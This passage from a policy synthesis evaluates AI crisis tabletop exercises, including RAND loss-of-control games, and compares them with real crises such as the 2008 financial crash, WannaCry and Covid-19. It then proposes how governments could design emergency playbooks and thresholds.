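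The two syntheses are probably not independent. The loss-of-control games overlapped in time with the European ones and included the European energy scenario, so some games may well count towards both totals. If so, agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it would be if it came from 43 separate games.

The Infinite Potential games also all start from the premise that advances in AGI outpace governance, so a player who concludes that the government is behind and needs to prepare is partly repeating what they were told in the briefing.

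The exercise format most clearly encourages requests for playbooks. Girven lists playbooks among the things RAND's exercises are meant to identify, and note-takers listen for them. Players also have two hours to advise a president on a crisis that nobody has planned for, so they would naturally want a plan. The repeated requests for playbooks in RAND's reports are therefore weak evidence about which threats need one.

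Requests for attribution depend more on the scenario. In the FlowGPT exercises, which also used RAND's method, participants knew that criminals were behind the attacks, and attribution was not among the issues that Shamir and colleagues list. Players usually wanted to know what the designers had left uncertain.

| Exercise | What players didn't know | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Who had launched the cyberattack | Rapid analysis of attacks and of who owns an AI agent |
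| Societal Warfare | How far a foreign state was behind the unrest | Rapid attribution |
| Two Moonshots | Whether claims about AGI were true | Better ways to judge such claims |
| FlowGPT | How dangerous the model was | Independent experts to evaluate it |

These requests still have some value even though the designers prompted them, because real attackers hide and AI developers do know more about their models than governments do. But a government can't use the games to decide whether to spend its next million on tracing attacks or on evaluating models. The general lesson is that officials need technical experts who can answer an unexpected question quickly.

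Agreeing on thresholds in advance has better support, because people called for it in exercises with different threats and formats. Participants in the FlowGPT exercises wanted to settle beforehand when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis. After RAND's economic games, Smith and colleagues recommended that legislators approve emergency spending powers in advance, to take effect when job losses pass a set level. The Brennan Center's games, which had opposing teams and no president to advise, led to a similar idea, that allies should promise to act if the president crosses a stated line. In all three cases, people who would agree to act may disagree about whether the moment has come.

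A threshold can also cause delay if people argue about where it lies or whether events have crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues give climate negotiations as an example. An exercise could test a draft threshold by giving several groups the same ambiguous evidence and asking each whether the threshold has been met. If the groups split evenly, the wording needs more work.

Intelligence Rising suggests that the lessons of an exercise depend heavily on the task players are given. The lessons Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw from it are mostly about races and cooperation. Its players compete over several fictional years, so they have time to create institutions and less reason to want an emergency plan.

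RAND could easily separate the effects of the exercise's format from those of the threat. It could ask some groups only what they would have wanted a year earlier, without mentioning capabilities or playbooks, and have someone who had not read the scenario sort the answers. Players can currently ask for everything without having to prioritize, so RAND could also give each group ten points to divide among its requests. If groups facing different threats all gave their points to the same two or three things, that would be much better evidence of a lasting need.

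### What preparation achieved in real crises

Real crises provide a check on exercises because they were not designed to make a point. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for Chatham House, compares the responses to three real crises using published research and interviews with experts. It focuses mainly on whether a crisis led to lasting international rules, rather than whether the response limited the damage.

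The financial crisis of 2007–08 is their example of preparation that worked. Central banks and finance ministries already had money, experts and emergency powers, and they understood fairly well how trouble at one bank spreads to others. They could therefore quickly lend to banks and guarantee deposits and debts. New rules followed, including Basel III capital requirements for banks. All the major economies were suffering at once, which helped them agree. But poorer countries had little say in the rules, and people still dispute how well the rescue worked.

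WannaCry is a more mixed case. The ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Britain had recently set up its National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical reputation helped it coordinate the response. But some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late, and the attack cost the health service £92 million. The most useful preparation was a software fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher, whom few planners would have included in an exercise, then stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

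Covid-19 shows that having an institution does not guarantee a coordinated response. The World Health Organization had an emergency committee and a response plan, and it declared an international emergency in January 2020. But it could not make governments follow its advice, and they adopted very different policies. Disputes over the origin of the virus and distrust of experts also made cooperation harder. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

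Mengesha and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that officials built their response networks during crises instead of beforehand. Governments did create the Financial Stability Board in response to the financial crisis, but it replaced an existing forum, and the main conclusion of Wilkinson and colleagues is that crises mostly strengthen existing institutions. If useful networks usually form during a crisis, good contacts may be enough, whereas the Chatham House reading is a reason for governments to give an institution staff, money and legal powers now.

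Three cases are too few to settle this. Finance had strong institutions, clear causes and widely shared harm, while the Covid-19 response had weak institutions and bitter arguments about blame. Any of these differences might explain the outcomes. The cases do suggest that the pilot's high ranking for coordination should be qualified. Naming a lead institution is easy, but one that cannot give orders or pay for anything may end up in the WHO's position.

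There is also some evidence that written plans help. American officials had drafted an amendment to phase down HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments were ready to accept it. When the politics changed, the draft helped countries reach the Kigali Amendment of 2016 relatively quickly. This was a negotiation rather than an emergency, and nobody has counted the similar drafts that have gone unused. It is still a useful precedent for playbooks, because the slow work of agreeing on definitions and duties took place without time pressure.

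Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that agreements of this kind have a fixed core, parts that negotiators can swap to suit the crisis, and enforcement through existing bodies. A government could write its playbooks the same way. The core would specify who calls the meeting, who speaks to the public, which experts to phone, and when any emergency power expires. Separate modules would cover quarantine, disconnecting a network or protecting a court.

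Planners could then give the same core to groups playing cyber, biological, authoritarian and terrorist scenarios, and note every line that participants have to ignore or rewrite. The authoritarian scenario would probably require the most changes. If only the president can call the meeting, the core fails when he is the threat, so it would need another way to convene it, perhaps through the legislature.
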